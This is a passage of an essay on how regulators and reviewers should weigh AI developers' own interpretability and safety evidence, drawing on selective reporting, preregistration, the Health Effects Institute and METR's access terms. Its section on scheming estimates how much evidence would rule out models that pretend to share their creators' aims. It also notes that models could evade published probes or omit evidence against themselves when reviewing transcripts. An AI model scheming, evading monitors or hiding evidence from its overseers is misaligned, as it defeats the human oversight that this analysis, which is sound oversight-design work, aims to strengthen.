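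An inflated estimate can lead to a more dangerous choice. Suppose a customer is deciding whether to replace an older model that has a 5% chance of being dangerous. The best estimate for the new model is 2.3%, so the customer should switch if the two models are otherwise alike. If the assessor reports 6.6% instead, the customer keeps the riskier model.

Douglas recounts that Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin defended a similar division of labour for science in general. They thought scientists should not have to consider the consequences of wrongly accepting a theory, and McMullin left those consequences to the people who apply the theory. Rudner had already replied to one version of this view. He argued that a scientist who says a hypothesis has probability p is accepting a second hypothesis, that p is the right number, and so has to decide whether the evidence for the second hypothesis is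 good enough.

The reply matters less for this kind of decision than it seems to. If the assessor thinks the test is equally likely to miss 10% or 30% of dangerous models, the average is 20%. One clean result therefore still gives a risk estimate of 2.3%, and the assessor needs no extra margin for being unsure. The assessor still has to judge how likely each figure is, but that judgement can be based on the evidence alone, and other people can see and dispute it.

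Douglas replies, more convincingly, that scientists make choices that aren't visible in the final probability. Her example is a 1978 study at Dow Chemical in which researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists evaluated the same slides from the female rats three times, with different results. In 1990 the paper industry requested a new reading, and the seven pathologists who did it settled their disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation afterwards. A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who counts them all as cancer.

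The pathologists couldn't be fully blinded because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver, so an expert could tell which slides came from heavily exposed rats. Most of the borderline growths were on those slides.

Interpretability researchers face similar choices when a feature could represent either role-play or deception. If they choose the alarming label whenever they are unsure, and a regulator then applies a cautious threshold, the stakes are again counted twice, once in the label and once in the threshold. If they choose the reassuring label, the regulator can't correct for it without knowing that the label was doubtful. Reporting the result under both labels would be better. According to Ohnesorge, Gregor Betz similarly proposes that scientists in general can avoid many value judgements by stating how uncertain a finding is and which assumptions it depends on. This doesn't work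 perfectly. Critics of the UN's climate reports argue that the reports' confidence scales are too coarse to convey the uncertainty, and that deciding which studies to include also requires a judgement.

Another objection is that judging research by its funder is a genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. Conolly makes a similar complaint about dismissing industry-funded work. The objection is right if the full record is available and other people can rerun the analysis, in which case a critic should find the error or accept the result. But when part of the record is missing, the source is evidence about the missing part. A reader who knows that a sponsor wanted a clean result and could have run five tests has reason to give less weight to a report of one clean result. Even a worthless reassurance isn't evidence that the model is dangerous,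 so the assessor's estimate would stay at the original 10%.

Needless caution also does harm, and not only to the developer. A delay can keep a useful medical or security tool from people who need it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that in many circumstances he would not want an unusually responsible developer to pause on its own, because it could use its models to reduce the risks that other companies create. Someone who considers only L will never relax any precaution, since D / (D + L) approaches zero as D does. But developers have an interest in exaggerating D, so they should have to itemise it.

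### How strong would evidence against scheming have to be?

An AI is "scheming" if it is misaligned, seeks power and plots against its creators, for example by pretending to share their aims. In *How will we update about scheming?* (2025), Greenblatt estimates a roughly 25% chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts will be scheming. If scheming is a big problem, he thinks there is a 45% chance that nobody will find a smoking gun before AI becomes very powerful. By my calculation, finding no smoking gun would therefore lower his 25% only to about 13%, even if models that weren't scheming never produced one.

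Elsewhere he considers a much more favourable case, in which the model's design, experiments on model organisms and the model's behaviour all suggest that it isn't scheming. He thinks there is perhaps a 15% chance of getting evidence that good, and that it might lower his estimate to around 3%. His target is 0.25%, roughly the existential risk over a company's lifetime at which he would find it acceptable to go ahead. To reach it, the developer would need further evidence that favoured safety by about 13 to 1. This could be evidence that the model isn't scheming or that the developer could control it if it were. He gives perhaps a 40% chance that a tenfold reduction through control would be infeasible at an acceptable cost.

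Under the threshold formula, a target of 0.25% implies that a wrong reassurance is about 400 times as bad as needless caution. Lowering the estimate from 25% to that target would require evidence that favours safety by about 130 to 1. One clean result in the worked example favours safety by 4.75 to 1, so a developer would need four independent clean results. Interpretability tools that share a blind spot could not provide evidence that strong, however many the developer ran, unless together they covered more than 99% of the ways a model might scheme.

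These figures are one researcher's judgement, and the strength of evidence needed depends heavily on the initial risk estimate. Someone who begins at 5% needs evidence of only about 21 to 1 to reach the same target. But both people can apply the same standard to each piece of evidence, and both can ask for a lot of reassuring evidence without treating it as inferior.

Alarming evidence from inside a model may also face a high bar in practice. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* predicts that a suspicious probe result would not persuade enough people to take costly action unless they could also see the model do something bad. If so, a higher bar for reassuring findings could partly make the two standards more even. I would rather correct the excessive scepticism about alarms, because a decision-maker who ignores both kinds of finding learns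 nothing from the research. An alarm can also lead researchers to an input on which the model visibly misbehaves, which is a good reason to at least investigate it.

### Comparing the possible rules

A decision-maker could respond to these arguments in several ways:

| Rule | What it would mean in the worked example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A uniform higher bar for exculpatory findings | Every developer needs two clean results instead of one | A sponsor can get round it with more hidden tests |
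| A bar that rises with the sponsor's gain | The more the sponsor gains, the more clean results it needs | It penalises a sponsor that has disclosed everything |
| One standard of evidence with an asymmetric threshold | The probability of danger must be below 3.2%, after allowing for possible selection | Someone has to estimate D, L and the chance of selection |
| Extra credit for findings against interest | A flag counts for more if the sponsor would have preferred to hide it | The sponsor's real interest may be unclear |

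A uniform higher bar is simple and doesn't require anyone to guess at motives. Two clean results would lower the probability of danger to about 0.5% if they came from the only two tests run. But a sponsor that ran ten tests in private would get at least two clean results for 62% of dangerous models, and if it reported only two, the true probability of danger would be about 6.5%. And a developer that ran two tests on a safe model and reported both would fail to meet the bar about 10% of the time. Felgenhauer and Xu (2020), in *The Face Value of Arguments With and Without Manipulation*, identify a similar problem in a general model of persuasion, where a higher threshold makes it harder to find a surprising result by honest experiment and so may encourage manipulation.

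Theory better supports a standard of proof that rises with the sponsor's gain. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models someone who can run tests in private and hide unfavourable results. If the tests are accurate enough, this person can still persuade a decision-maker by showing enough favourable results. But if there is a limit on how many results they can show, persuasion becomes impossible once they have too much to gain, because they would keep testing until they had enough favourable results to reach the limit.

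For interpretability, I would use the sponsor's gain only to estimate the chance that the developer selected which result to report. An assessor might put the chance that the developer picked the result from five tests at 5% for a paper on a retired model, but at 40% for a result released a week before a launch. After one clean result, the probability of danger would then be 2.5% in the first case and 4.3% in the second, on opposite sides of the threshold. If the developer showed convincingly that it had reported every test, both figures would fall to 2.3%. A standard of proof tied directly to the sponsor's gain would stay high even then, so the developer would have less reason to disclose.

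The same reasoning supports giving extra weight to findings that go against the sponsor's interest. In the worked example, a single honestly reported flag raises the probability of danger from 10% to 64%. If a sponsor hides flags whenever it can and still reports one, all five of its tests must have raised flags, and the model is almost certainly dangerous. Di Tillio and colleagues find something similar in their model, where selecting favourable patients makes bad news "particularly convincing". CIIT's discovery that formaldehyde causes cancer in rats deserved this extra weight.

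Credit for publishing an alarming finding should be less automatic for AI developers, because such a finding isn't always against their interest. The credit should also apply only to that finding. A developer that publishes a worrying result about an old model has not shown that it reported every test of the new one.

The asymmetric threshold seems to me the best of these rules, provided that the assessor also discounts findings for possible selection by the developer. The threshold requires more certainty when a mistake would be worse, and the developer can remove the discount by disclosing more. The numbers will be rough, but the other rules also depend on guesses about stakes and incentives, and they make those guesses harder to see.

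The threshold can depend heavily on who sets it. A developer bears most of the losses from delaying its own model, while other people bear much of the harm if the model is dangerous. If the developer counted only the part of L that falls on itself, it might treat a wrong reassurance as five times as bad as a delay instead of 30 times. Its threshold would then be about 17%, and it would release a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous without any reassuring evidence.

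## Which safeguards make a developer's own evidence more credible?

A developer can remove the discount for selective reporting by showing that it reported every test. Its word alone is not enough, because a developer that had hidden four tests would give the same assurance. Researchers in medicine and environmental science have worked on this problem for decades, and their safeguards prevent different kinds of distortion.

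### Registering the analysis in advance

Registration stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. Before they begin, they give someone else a dated plan that states what they will measure and how.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large heart disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute before and after registration became standard. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 published later. Other things changed too, including improvements in ordinary treatment that make it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. But the drop is very large, and because a public body funded the trials, commercial interest probably wasn't the only thing inflating the earlier results.

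For a deception probe, the plan would specify the model version, the layer, the conversations, the score that counts as suspicious, and the result that would count as a failure. If the plan is confidential, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. Someone outside the company would have to keep count of the hashes. Otherwise, the developer could register 20 plans and reveal only the one that worked.

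Registration is easier to cheat on in interpretability than in medicine. A drug trial takes years to enrol patients, and many people know when it started. A probe can run in minutes, so a developer could try 20 versions in private and then register the one that gave a favourable result. It would be safer for an outsider to choose the test after the developer has fixed the probe. For example, the outsider could plant flaws in 30 models and mix those models with harmless ones. If the probe caught all 30, its miss rate for flaws of that kind would be below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

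The main drawback of preregistration is that it restricts exploratory work, since nobody can register a plan to find something they haven't thought of. Researchers can reduce this problem by exploring half of the data freely and then registering a test to run on the other half.

Registration also does little if nobody compares the plan with the paper. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes correctly. Together, the papers left out 354 planned outcomes and included 357 new ones without identifying them as additions.

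### Reporting every test

A complete record of tests prevents a developer from hiding the ones that went badly. AI developers can easily keep one because their computers can log every job automatically. A reviewer could then compare the log with the published results and ask about any missing runs.

Preparing records for outsiders can also reveal things the developer missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three of the four break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set the search had overlooked, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter passed 9.2 million of these to Claude for review, and the search found no other cases as bad.

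No team of people can read 9.2 million transcripts, so reviewers have to rely on AI systems for much of the reading, as did the researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of those researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If the models under investigation also do the reading, they could in principle leave out evidence against themselves.

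A log includes only the tests that someone ran. If a developer never looked for subtle deception, even a complete log would contain no evidence about it.

### Opening the analysis to critics

Even with registration and full reporting, the results depend on the developer's assumptions. To test those assumptions, critics need the data and code as well as the published paper, as they did with the formaldehyde model.

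Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that AI test results can also change with small choices, such as the order of the answer options or whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended. Anthropic recommends documenting each test's configuration so that others can reproduce it.

A developer could publish a lot of interpretability data without publishing the model. For example, it could release the activations from one layer for 4,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. If each token has 10,000 numbers at two bytes apiece, the data would take up 160 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Critics could train their own probes on the data, try other thresholds and test whether the developer's probe beats one trained on shuffled labels. They couldn't steer the model or try new prompts, because both require running it.

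Developers have some reason to hesitate before releasing their data and probes. Activations reveal something about a model's design, and transcripts can contain customers' data or working attacks. Someone could also train a model to evade a published probe.

### What replication requires

An outside team that repeats the work can catch mistakes that the developer's own staff wouldn't notice. How much access it needs depends on the claim:

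| The developer's claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The probe flagged nothing | Activations for the same conversations, and labelled examples for testing the probe |
| Suppressing these features did not change the model's behaviour | The ability to run the model and edit its activations |
| This feature represents role-play, not deception | The dictionary of features, and activations on new text |
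| The method would have caught a hidden goal | Permission to train flawed copies of the model |
| Training gave the model no reason to hide its reasoning | Training data, reward rules and earlier versions of the model |

Training a new dictionary also takes a lot of computing power, which a university group would usually have to get from the developer.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that external evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their work less rigorous. They propose a taxonomy of access because evaluators and companies have no common way to describe the access an evaluator received.

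A rival company testing a developer's models may only be able to send them prompts. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models through special access with relaxed safety filters, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Neither company depended on the other for money, which is an advantage, but with this access they could only test the models' behaviour. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests.

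In November 2026, OpenAI went further by bringing in four outside assessors. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, which counts in its favour, but it is still awkward for an independent assessor to evaluate a possible buyer. Goodfire plans to publish findings as the work goes on, but the work could be very useful to OpenAI without giving outsiders much reason to trust a reassuring result.

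### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt and is meant to let readers discount a biased source. But George Loewenstein, Sunita Sah and Daylian Cain warned in *The Unintended Consequences of Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2012) that disclosure can make advice worse.

In one of the experiments behind this warning, volunteers estimated how much money a jar of coins held after a brief look from a distance, with help from an adviser who had seen it close up. Some advisers were paid more when the volunteer's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average, while those paid for high guesses suggested about $20. When advisers in the second group had to disclose how they were paid, their suggestions rose to about $24. The volunteers discounted this advice, but not by enough, and they guessed higher than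 volunteers who hadn't been told about the conflict.

Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and they may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning. This evidence comes from strangers guessing at coins, so it may apply less to a developer's scientists, who have reputations to protect. Sah and Loewenstein later found that when advisers could avoid a conflict, having to disclose it led many of them to do so. Disclosure therefore seems more useful when it changes what the sponsor does than when it only adds a line at the end of a paper.

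A disclosure is also more useful when it is specific. Readers who learn that the developer removed the evidence for a study's third conclusion know which conclusion they can't check, whereas readers told only that the developer paid for the study have to guess how much to discount it.

### The Health Effects Institute

A sponsor can adopt every one of these safeguards and still pick researchers whose views it likes. The strongest precedent for taking that choice away from the sponsor is the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston nonprofit that studies the health effects of air pollution. The EPA and the motor industry set it up in 1980 because neither trusted research the other had paid for. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor.

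The EPA and the manufacturers each pay about half of HEI's core budget, but they don't run its studies. A committee of independent scientists decides what to study, invites proposals and picks the teams. A second committee, which had no part in choosing or supervising the study, reviews each team's final report and writes a commentary. HEI publishes both, regardless of which sponsor the results favor, and takes no position on what the regulations should be.

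HEI's best-known test involved a study it hadn't funded. In 1993, Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard published the Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After they adjusted for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. In 1997, the EPA used this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society to support a strict new limit on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality.

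Harvard and the Cancer Society agreed to let HEI organise a reanalysis instead. HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and appointed a panel of experts to oversee it. The team compared a sample of the original questionnaires and death certificates with the computer files, then recalculated the main results, getting 28% where Harvard had got 26%.

Krewski's team then tried to overturn the result by using different statistical models and adding variables that the original researchers had left out. The link between fine particles and deaths mostly held up, but the effect was larger among less educated people, and in the Cancer Society data it shrank when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. HEI published all of these findings in 2000.

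The disputed finding here was alarming, and industry had the most to gain if it was overturned, but the same procedure would work for a reassuring finding. Its handling of data would also suit AI, because the outside team could examine the confidential records while the public saw only the team's methods and results.

HEI has also published corrections to its own work. In 2002, researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that a default setting in their statistical software had inflated an HEI-funded estimate of how many more people die on days with more particle pollution. The corrected estimate was 0.27% more deaths for each additional 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre, down from 0.41%.

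But the reanalysis took about three years and didn't satisfy everyone. In 2018 the EPA proposed to limit its use of studies whose raw data were not public, which could have excluded Six Cities despite the reanalysis.

### What an AI version would need

An AI version of HEI could copy the two committees fairly easily, but the funding would be harder to copy. HEI's sponsors wanted different answers, so each had a reason to watch the other. AI developers compete with one another, but they all gain if the public believes that advanced models are safe. A fund that only developers paid into would be closer to CIIT. A substantial share of the money would have to come from governments, or from insurers and large customers, who lose money if a model turns out to be dangerous.

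It would also need to be much faster, because three years is several generations of models. The institute would have to keep teams on retainer and sign access agreements before anyone knew the results. The teams would work on the developer's computers, with permission to edit activations and train flawed copies of the model. Someone other than the developer would have to rule on disputed redactions.

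Developers might agree to independent testing even if no law required it. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* cites Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash ratings for cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part even though testing is voluntary. But crash tests are easier to standardise than interpretability research, and testers can buy a car without the manufacturer's cooperation.

For now, the developer usually pays or chooses its evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to put evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and acknowledges that no settled way to fund it exists. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government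 funding would be better.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a larger problem than the fee. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

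### METR's terms in 2026

METR has reviewed more of these companies' claims than most outsiders, and its terms changed a good deal within a few months:

| METR's work | The developer's power over publication | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to approve the post | That it had needed approval |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter, 20 October | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic had redacted nothing |
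| Two reports on automated AI research at Anthropic, 5 November | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Whether it had, and whether findings depended on what it removed |
| Team embedded at Anthropic, announced 15 October | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories | That it disagrees with a redaction |

In June, METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their October review before Anthropic announced wider access. They made minor wording changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change their conclusions.

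A veto matters even if the developer never uses it. Readers see only the reviews that the developer allowed, so a favourable one is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason that a reported clean test is. But the October review was quite critical and Anthropic allowed it, which is some evidence that the company wasn't using the veto to protect itself.

METR described the November terms in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed what it could and could not discuss. In its spring assessment of four companies, METR had reported almost no important redactions.

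Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the company's faster progress would damage it commercially and help others speed up too. That concern is reasonable, and it would also apply to some interpretability findings. But as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, readers then have to trust METR's judgement. HEI had a similar problem and gave its confidential data to a new team under a separate panel, whereas nobody outside Anthropic has checked METR's reading of the redacted evidence.

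METR has the most freedom under the newest arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and that independence rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

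Excluding architectural details could hinder interpretability work, because it is hard to interpret a computation without knowing how the model's parts connect. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share such details after internal approval when the case is important enough. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, which covers narrow investigations, have less freedom because they need the company's approval to publish.

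### Is METR independent enough?

The writer SE Gyges argued in September 2026 that METR is not independent enough of the companies it evaluates. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, which partly answers this criticism. But AI companies give METR access to their models and free use of them, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer that disliked a review could hurt METR by withdrawing these, and could hire another evaluator next time.

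In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. That answers people who call METR an auditor, but the public still doesn't have one. Under the October terms, Anthropic can no longer block METR's findings, which addresses one part of the criticism, but Anthropic still decides who gets access.

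OpenAI keeps more control. Apollo Research, another of its four assessors, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that the company chooses which staff the assessors may speak to. The objection is sound despite the magazine's interest, because the staff most worried about a model may not be among those OpenAI chooses.

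### Risk reports or safety cases

The type of document a developer writes could also bias the evidence in it. Redwood Research argues that writing a safety case would be bad for researchers' thinking because it puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe, so it would rather they wrote a risk report. A commenter on Redwood's blog replied that the label would make little difference, because researchers who would leave an extreme danger out of a safety case would have little more incentive to put it in a risk report.

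Aviation provides some support for Redwood. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had mostly assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

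The commenter also has a point, because renaming a document doesn't necessarily change its contents. Anthropic calls its August 2026 document a risk report, but most of its main claims about misalignment are that some harm is unlikely or some risk is low. It does include a section on how those claims could be wrong. A developer could do more to counter the bias by giving a second team the same data and asking it to make the best case that the model is dangerous. This would take some staff time, and outsiders could compare that case with the developer's original one.

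### What the law adds

Nearly all of these arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic says in its scaling policy that it will "work towards" regular outside review of its risk reports, and Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change the policy at any time.

A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. State laws of this kind mostly hold developers to safety frameworks that they write themselves, so an Illinois auditor will probably look at interpretability evidence only if the developer's framework relies on it. Even then, the auditor may confirm that the work took place but not repeat it.

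Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, and it may appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording doesn't mention activations or interpretability, but it seems broad enough to cover them. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. The EU's code of practice is vaguer about the evaluators that developers bring in themselves. Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

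The Commission may not have the power to examine models that a developer uses only internally, which are the models that matter most. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a developer could argue that this exemption covers internal use.

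## Would a higher standard discourage safety research?

A developer that pays to study its own model hopes to gain something from the result. If regulators and reviewers never accept reassuring results, the developer gains less and may pay for less research. The expected gain from a study is roughly

expected gain = (p × V) + B − (a × H) − C

Here p is the chance that the study gives a reassuring result that decision-makers accept, and V is what acceptance is worth to the developer. B is the value of everything else the developer gets from the work, such as a way to fix the model. The chance of an alarming result is a, the developer's loss from one is H, and the study costs C.

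A higher standard for reassuring findings lowers p, possibly by a lot, because current tools can't provide evidence strong enough to meet Greenblatt's target for scheming. But the developer would still pay for the study if B were large enough, even if p were zero.

### How chemical companies responded

Companies often have good reasons not to study the harm their products might do. The law professor Wendy Wagner points out in *Commons Ignorance* (2004) that safety research costs money and rarely gives a definite answer. Customers can't easily check claims about long-term safety, so a good result does little to increase sales, and competitors who make the same chemical can use it for free. A bad result does lasting damage even if it's unclear whether it applies to people. In American injury lawsuits, the victim usually has to prove that the product caused the harm, and the company's own research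 may supply that proof.

In 1980, many women who used tampons fell ill with toxic shock syndrome. The US Center for Disease Control asked the manufacturers for safety research and received almost none. It then ran its own study and isolated the cause within three to four weeks. The manufacturers had little to gain from investigating the cause, though it was evidently not hard to find.

A cautious default can encourage research. If the regulator already assumes that any dose of a chemical carries some risk, research can hardly make the company's position worse and may improve it. Wagner thinks the EPA's straight-line default gave companies a strong incentive to jointly fund research on how chemicals cause cancer, including the work on chloroform.

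This incentive depends on the company having some chance of displacing the default, but companies have kept paying for research even when their chances looked poor. Merrell Dow put the drug Bendectin on the market with little safety testing and later lost lawsuits over birth defects. The legal scholar Joseph Sanders, whom Wagner cites, called the company's later studies a "lose-lose proposition", because plaintiffs would use any evidence of harm against the company and attack the smallest flaw in a study that found no harm. Research on Bendectin nevertheless peaked after the verdicts and eventually showed that the drug causes birth defects extremely rarely, if at all.

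The formaldehyde industry was just as persistent. It was still paying for work on Conolly's model in 2023, even though the EPA had long doubted the model. In both cases V was very large, so even a small chance of acceptance could justify the cost.

These examples suggest that a high standard doesn't easily stop research when a lot of money depends on the answer. They don't show how much research a more lenient standard would have produced, and Wagner doesn't measure that either. A cautious default also gives the company a reason to look for a mechanism that makes its chemical look safer, but little reason to look for one that makes it look worse.

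### A screening example

A high bar may also discourage developers whose models are dangerous, which would be a benefit. The economist Aleksey Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, models a regulator who can't tell good innovations from bad ones, and proponents who can. The regulator first commits to a test. Each proponent then decides whether to pay for a trial, and does so only if

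chance of passing ≥ cost of the trial / benefit of approval

Suppose a study of an AI model costs the developer 10 and acceptance is worth 40. The developer will pay only if its model has more than a 25% chance of passing. Three possible bars give very different results:

| Bar | Safe models that pass | Dangerous models that pass | Expected gain if safe | Expected gain if dangerous | Who pays for a study |
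|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 50% | +26 | +10 | Both |
| Middle | 60% | 10% | +14 | −6 | Only developers of safe models |
| High | 20% | 1% | −2 | −9.6 | Nobody |

If there are 900 safe models and 100 dangerous ones, the low bar lets through 810 safe models and 50 dangerous ones. The middle bar lets through 540 safe models and no dangerous ones, because the developers of dangerous models never apply. Under the high bar nobody pays for a study, so the regulator accepts no models and learns nothing about them.

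Once the bar is high enough to deter the developers of dangerous models, raising it further only keeps out safe ones. A bar that 24% of dangerous models and 75% of safe ones could pass would still deter those developers, and it would let through 675 safe models instead of 540. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts the right level at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes before a drug's approval. A test that a useless drug had slightly less than a 15% chance of passing would deter a company that knew its drug was useless, and it would be much more lenient than the conventional 5%.

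This assumes that developers know whether their own models are dangerous. If they did, there would be much less need for interpretability. Suppose instead that every developer knows only that its model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Under the middle bar, each has a 55% chance of passing, so all of them pay. Then 540 safe models and 10 dangerous ones pass, so 1.8% of the accepted models are dangerous. With the more lenient 24% bar, the figure is 3.4%, just above the 3.2% threshold in the earlier worked example. So when developers are unsure about their own models, a stricter bar can improve safety even though it deters nobody.

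Tetenov shows that the screening can still work when proponents are uncertain, but only under certain conditions. It can fail if success is worth far more to the proponent than a mediocre result. In his example, approval is worth 10 if the innovation is good, 1 if it is useless and nothing if it is harmful, and a trial costs 0.5. A proponent who sees a 90% chance of harm and a 10% chance of success still expects to gain 0.34 by running the trial, while the regulator expects to lose 0.06. An AI developer hoping for an extremely valuable product might take a similar gamble.

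The study also has to be expensive enough to discourage developers from searching for a favourable result. If a developer can run an existing probe for $10,000 and acceptance is worth $40 million, it will run the probe whenever the chance of passing exceeds 0.025%. It can also try again after a failure. If a dangerous model passes 10% of the time and each attempt costs $1 million, the developer's expected gain from another attempt is $3 million. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) makes the same point about drug trials, where a good threshold discourages companies from searching for a favourable result only to the extent that collecting data is expensive.

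When tests are cheap, there is therefore less reason to rely on their cost to keep dangerous models away. There is also less reason to worry that a higher standard would discourage research, because a developer loses little by running a probe that will probably not convince anyone. A higher standard is most likely to discourage the expensive work of building a better test and measuring what it misses.

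### The incentive not to look

Developers may also avoid research because they fear the results. Suppose a developer's model has a 60% chance of passing under the middle bar, and the study has a 5% chance of producing an alarming result. If any alarm leads to a delay that costs 400, the expected loss is 20. The developer's expected gain falls from 14 to −6, so it doesn't run the study. If an alarm first leads only to a follow-up study that costs 40, the expected loss is 2, and the developer still expects to gain 12.

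How much an alarming finding hurts the developer also depends on what the developer could have done without the study. If a cautious default already prevents the release, weak evidence of danger changes very little. If the developer was free to release the model without any research, the same evidence takes away that freedom. A rule that restricts models on weak evidence of danger therefore discourages research mainly when unexamined models face no restriction.

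AI developers can usually release a model without any interpretability evidence, so a rule that restricted models after every suspicious probe result would mainly penalise the developers who run probes. The regulator could avoid this by applying the same restrictions to models that nobody has examined. Wagner proposes something similar for polluters, using "penalty defaults" that assume the worst until the company provides credible evidence against it. She adds that the default must not be too optimistic. If the truth could be worse, the company again has a reason not to find out.

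A developer can also investigate privately and not disclose what it finds. It still gets most of B, because it can fix the model, and it avoids the damage of a public alarm. AI developers seem more likely to do this than to remain completely ignorant, since they need to know why their products misbehave. A duty to report findings might solve this problem, which a duty to do research wouldn't.

### What a reporting duty can achieve

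Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to tell the EPA about new information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical poses a substantial risk. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, the provision was a response to concern that manufacturers had not promptly disclosed the dangers of their chemicals. One example was vinyl chloride, which gave workers a rare liver cancer. Companies now generally have 30 days to report, according to EPA guidance.

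The threshold for reporting is deliberately low. The EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) tells companies to consider reporting a significant increase in animal tumours immediately, without first weighing it against other evidence. Some companies had been explaining such results away. The more serious the possible harm, the less a company should rely on the argument that few people are exposed.

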